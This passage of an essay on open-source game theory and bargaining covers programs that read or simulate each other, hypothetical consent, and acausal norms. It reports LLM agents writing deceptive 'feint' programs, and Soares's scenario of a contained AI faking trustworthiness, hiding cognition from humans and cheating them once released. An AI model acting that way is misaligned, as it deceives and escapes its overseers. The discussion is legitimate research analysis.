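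Suppose ε is 5% and both players submit this program. The first program may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each program has a 5% chance of giving outright, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program gives, and each program back up the chain copies the one it ran, so both players get $3.

If the other program gives with probability q, this program gives with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The other player can then expect

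(1 − q) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

This rises with q whenever ε is below two thirds, so the other player does best to submit a program that always gives. The table uses an ε of 5%.

| What the other program does | Chance that this program gives | Other player expects | This player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same code | 100% | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Gives 60% of the time | 62% | $2.26 | $2.18 |
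| Always takes | 5% | $1.15 | $0.95 |

A program that always takes can exploit this one slightly. Lowering ε to 1% would cut the exploiter's gain from 15 cents to 3, but would lengthen the average chain between two cooperative programs to 99 simulations.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round of a repeated game and then copying the opponent's last move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that his program can also cooperate with FairBot, so the players don't have to choose the same method.

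With three players, simulation becomes harder. If ε is 5% and each program runs the other two, every program starts an average of 1.9 new simulations, and the process may never end. If a program runs only one of the others, chosen at random, and finds that it takes, the program may be unable to tell whether that player is greedy or is punishing the third. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same random numbers. These fix the length of the simulated history in advance, and each program can then see what everyone did in every earlier round.

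### Are the programs negotiating?

None of this requires an unusual decision theory. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent who follows causal decision theory can submit any of these programs, because a program that reads another is causally affected by it. Letting the programs read each other also amounts to the players exchanging long messages, so these programs show that agents can reach agreement without conversation, but don't show that they can do so without any contact.

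The Prisoner's Dilemma, as a collective action problem, also leaves very little to negotiate. Other games have several good outcomes, such as the possible prices for a van. Barasz and colleagues say that the natural versions of FairBot turn these games into bargaining problems without offering insight into how to resolve them. Three agents who must divide a prize by majority agreement would face a still harder problem.

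Agents that simulate each other come closer to haggling. Oesterheld's method can turn any rule for replying to an opponent's last move into a program, so a program that expected a demand for $8 out of $10 could reply with a demand of its own. But someone still has to choose the rule, and two players may choose rules that never lead to agreement.

The proofs show that neither player gains by changing his program if both have submitted the right ones, but they don't show that either has reason to expect the right one from the other. If each player expects the other to submit a program that always takes, neither has reason to submit anything better. The Center on Long-Term Risk advises researchers to ask what AI bargainers would plausibly believe about each other, instead of what would happen in equilibrium.

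### Language models that read code

People wrote all the programs described so far, but AI agents may soon write their own. A program in this sense could be a prompt that a person gives to a language model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies, which would avoid formal proofs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with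 a random string.

The models were less accurate with programs that randomize. This matters because Oesterheld's program and the acceptance rule both randomize. A model that mistakes a low chance of yielding for a high one may make a demand that the rule should have deterred.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each match, every agent could read its opponent's previous program and write a new one. They did this ten times, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid. Another model judged that about 90% of the programs written after the first match reacted to the opponent's last one. This repeated rewriting is much closer to offer and counter-offer than a single exchange of code is.

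But the agents' instructions affected how honest the exchange was. Some were told to avoid deception, some were told only to maximize their score, and others were allowed to mislead their opponents through the code itself. Only this last group often wrote feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The feints did not help them do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the scores to simulate evolution, pure score-maximizers took over in the coin game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the honest or the deceptive agents could become established. The researchers didn't test larger groups or settings where agents can see only part of each other's code.

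Oesterheld recalls an earlier example of deception by code, from a tournament around 2014 in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner included such words and defected anyway. Access to another agent's code therefore meets the requirement of shared information only if the reader can tell what the code will do.

### Guessing what the other side would accept

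People often settle terms without talking or reading each other's minds, which Schelling called tacit bargaining. In one of his informal experiments, two players, A and B, each had to name heads or tails without communicating. If both said heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed. If they disagreed, they got nothing. Sixteen of the 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B's, although B would have preferred tails. Heads comes to mind first for most people, and each player expected the other to know this.

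Each player's choice depended on what they expected the other to choose, but nobody took account of B's interests. B could refuse heads only by giving up $2. If custom had favoured tails, A would have had to make the same concession. Tacit bargaining can therefore settle who gets more without giving either side a reason to think the result fair.

Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and other psychologists have proposed that people also use "virtual bargaining", working out what they would agree to if they could talk, then doing it. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow lane with a passing place just behind one of them, that driver reverses because both can see that they would have agreed to this. In one of the psychologists' experiments, players marked boxes to help a partner find rewards. The same mark could mean "open this" in one round and "avoid this" in the next, and partners usually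 worked out which it meant without having agreed on a code.

Virtual bargaining takes both sides' interests into account, so it is a better model of the commenter's idea than Schelling's coin game. But like the commenter's imagined negotiation, it would permit robbery unless it started from an acceptable fallback outcome.

### A threatener who rehearses

Suppose the firm that received the worthless legal claim uses software to answer such letters, and the software pays any demand below the $30,000 it would cost to defend a suit. The sender gets a copy of the software and tests it with demands of $10,000, $20,000, $29,000 and $31,000. It rejects only the last, so he demands $29,000 from the firm.

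His terms respond closely to the firm's. He knows everything relevant about how it decides, and his copy of its software may have turned down several offers. If the software makes counter-offers, he can read those too. But all the information goes to him, and he uses every refusal to find a demand the firm won't refuse. One of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents did something similar in the coin game. It listed its possible moves, simulated how a greedy opponent would reply to each, and chose the one that left it with the highest score.

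The table compares this threatener with the other processes.

| Process | Do terms respond to each other? | Can each side refuse without loss? | Are counter-offers possible? | Do they share information? | Who consents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy programs | Only by matching or not | Yes, each still gets $1 | No | Yes, all the code | Whoever submits each program |
| Proof-based programs | Yes | Yes | Not in this game | Yes, if they can read it | Whoever submits each program |
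| Programs that simulate each other | Yes | Almost, apart from the cost of ε | Yes, in larger games | Yes, if they can run it | Whoever submits each program |
| Schelling's coin game | Through expectations | Yes, but both then get nothing | No | Only what both already know | Each player, by choosing |
| Virtual bargaining | Through expectations | Depends on the fall-back outcome | Only imagined ones | Only what both already know | Nobody, until both act on it |
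| Threatener who simulates his target | Only his respond | No, he then sues | Only from the copy | No, only he learns anything | Nobody freely |

Oesterheld's program and the sender's rehearsal both run a copy of the other side, but the program uses the result to cooperate if the other side does, while the sender uses it to find the most he can extract. So the commenter can't call a process respectful just because each agent takes the other's reasoning into account.

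The target's policy matters as well. If the firm's software follows the acceptance rule, it pays a $29,000 demand just under 41% of the time, assuming a suit would still cost the sender $20,000. If the sender rehearsed enough times, he would learn that he can expect to lose slightly on every demand. Rehearsal then saves the firm trouble, because he learns this without sending a letter.

The software may not be able to tell whether it is answering a real letter or a rehearsal. Cooper and colleagues rely on the same limitation in their own programs, which play honestly in simulations because they can't tell simulations from real play. In a rehearsal, the firm loses nothing by refusing and may prevent a real demand. If a threatener rehearses 30 demands for every letter he sends, most of the demands the software answers will be rehearsals. This gives the firm another reason to refuse, but a sender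 who never rehearses will still take it to court if it does.

### Consent that nobody gave

The commenter accepted incentives based on what a respectful negotiation would have produced. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a well-known objection to this kind of reasoning. In his theory of justice, John Rawls had asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, before you knew its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make you sell it to me for $100 on Wednesday because you would have agreed to on Monday.

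One reply is that an imagined agreement is a way of checking whether terms are reasonable and isn't meant to bind anyone. If the plumber works out that he and the florist would have settled on $7,300, he has a good reason to offer that price, but she can still say no. Dworkin could accept this, since he thought an imagined agreement might point to some independent argument that the terms were fair. But then that argument justifies the terms, and the imagined agreement adds little.

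Another reply appeals to emergencies. A surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would almost certainly agree if he could, and most people think this respects him. It would not respect him if the surgeon knew he had religious objections to the operation. What a person would have said can therefore matter morally, but mainly when nobody can ask him and delay would do serious harm. The painting case is different because the buyer could have asked.

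A person can consent to a program's decisions by choosing to submit it. A florist who reads FairBot's rules and lets it act for her has consented in advance to whatever those rules produce, much as a person does when she gives a lawyer authority to settle a case. Likewise, the imagined rounds inside Oesterheld's program are only steps towards a choice that its user has authorized. But the user has agreed to much less than the program's output suggests if she didn't understand it, or if another party copied it and used it to rehearse threats against her.

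### Agreements with strangers

Some writers extend logical dialogue to agents who will never have any contact. In the usual example, two distant civilizations simulate each other and discover that they could trade. The first makes beautiful paperclips because the second values them, and the second raises happy animals in return, though neither ever sees what the other has done. Here the decision theory does matter, because neither civilization's choices can affect the other causally.

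Andrew Critch, who proposed boundaries as a limit on what negotiators may put at stake, thinks this story is misleading. In *acausal normalcy*, he argues that reasoning takes much less computation than simulation. Civilizations could write arguments about each other that avoid infinite regress, as FairBot's proof does, and the proof of one related lemma is only six lines long. He also thinks that individual trades matter less than norms many different civilizations would endorse, and that moral philosophers have long been looking for such norms in a rough way.

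Critch expects many of these norms to concern respect for boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering her home. He thinks alien civilizations should likewise get our consent "in some fashion" before they visit Earth. He also urges readers to take time to decide whether they like the idea of such norms, so that they can reject them. But he doesn't explain how a civilization could get consent from people it can't contact. If the civilization relies on what those people would have said, Dworkin's objection applies.

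Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked why civilizations would settle on norms when they could each work out what they valued and merge their goals into one. He added that most of the participants might be AI systems whose makers had lost control of them. Critch answered that merging leaves an agent open to exploitation. Another party could get more weight by exaggerating how strongly it wants things, so the agents would first need rules about whether and how to merge. Another critic thought boundaries survive among people mainly because anyone who crosses them can expect a fight, which might not hold between people and much more powerful AI systems.

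Nate Soares, who devised functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, has argued that logical decision theory doesn't entitle weak parties to good treatment. An agent that follows the theory cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent normally defects.

Soares imagines people who have locked up a powerful AI that wants only paperclips. They might offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. This works only if their decision to release it depends on whether it will keep the bargain. If they understand part of its code and guess that there is a 50% chance it is honest, they may release it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than nothing. But they would have released a dishonest AI for the same reason, and a dishonest AI would get twice as many paperclips by keeping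 the whole universe.

The AI has a reason to show humans that it is trustworthy, but a stronger reason to seem trustworthy when it isn't. It could also keep parts of its mind that more capable aliens can understand but humans can't, and then cooperate with the aliens while cheating the humans. People who understood its mind well enough to rule this out could probably build an AI that wanted to help them, so Soares thinks they would gain little from the bargain.

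Critch and Soares disagree less than this contrast suggests. Critch says that such norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and he does not offer them as a solution to AI safety. He and Soares still disagree about how much other civilizations would care how an agent treats weaker parties. If enough of them refused to deal with anyone who had mistreated a weaker party, a powerful agent might behave well to protect its future trade. Soares doubts that many would refuse, or that their trade would be worth more to the AI than the resources it could take from humans.

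Barasz and colleagues describe a program, PrudentBot, whose behavior fits Soares's side. It cooperates with FairBot but takes from any program that gives to everyone. They defend this with the example of someone who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital but almost certainly won't, so in a sense it is cooperating with her. She feels no duty to repay it by infecting her friends. They think that if the virus could predict what she would do and mutate accordingly, she might well negotiate with it.
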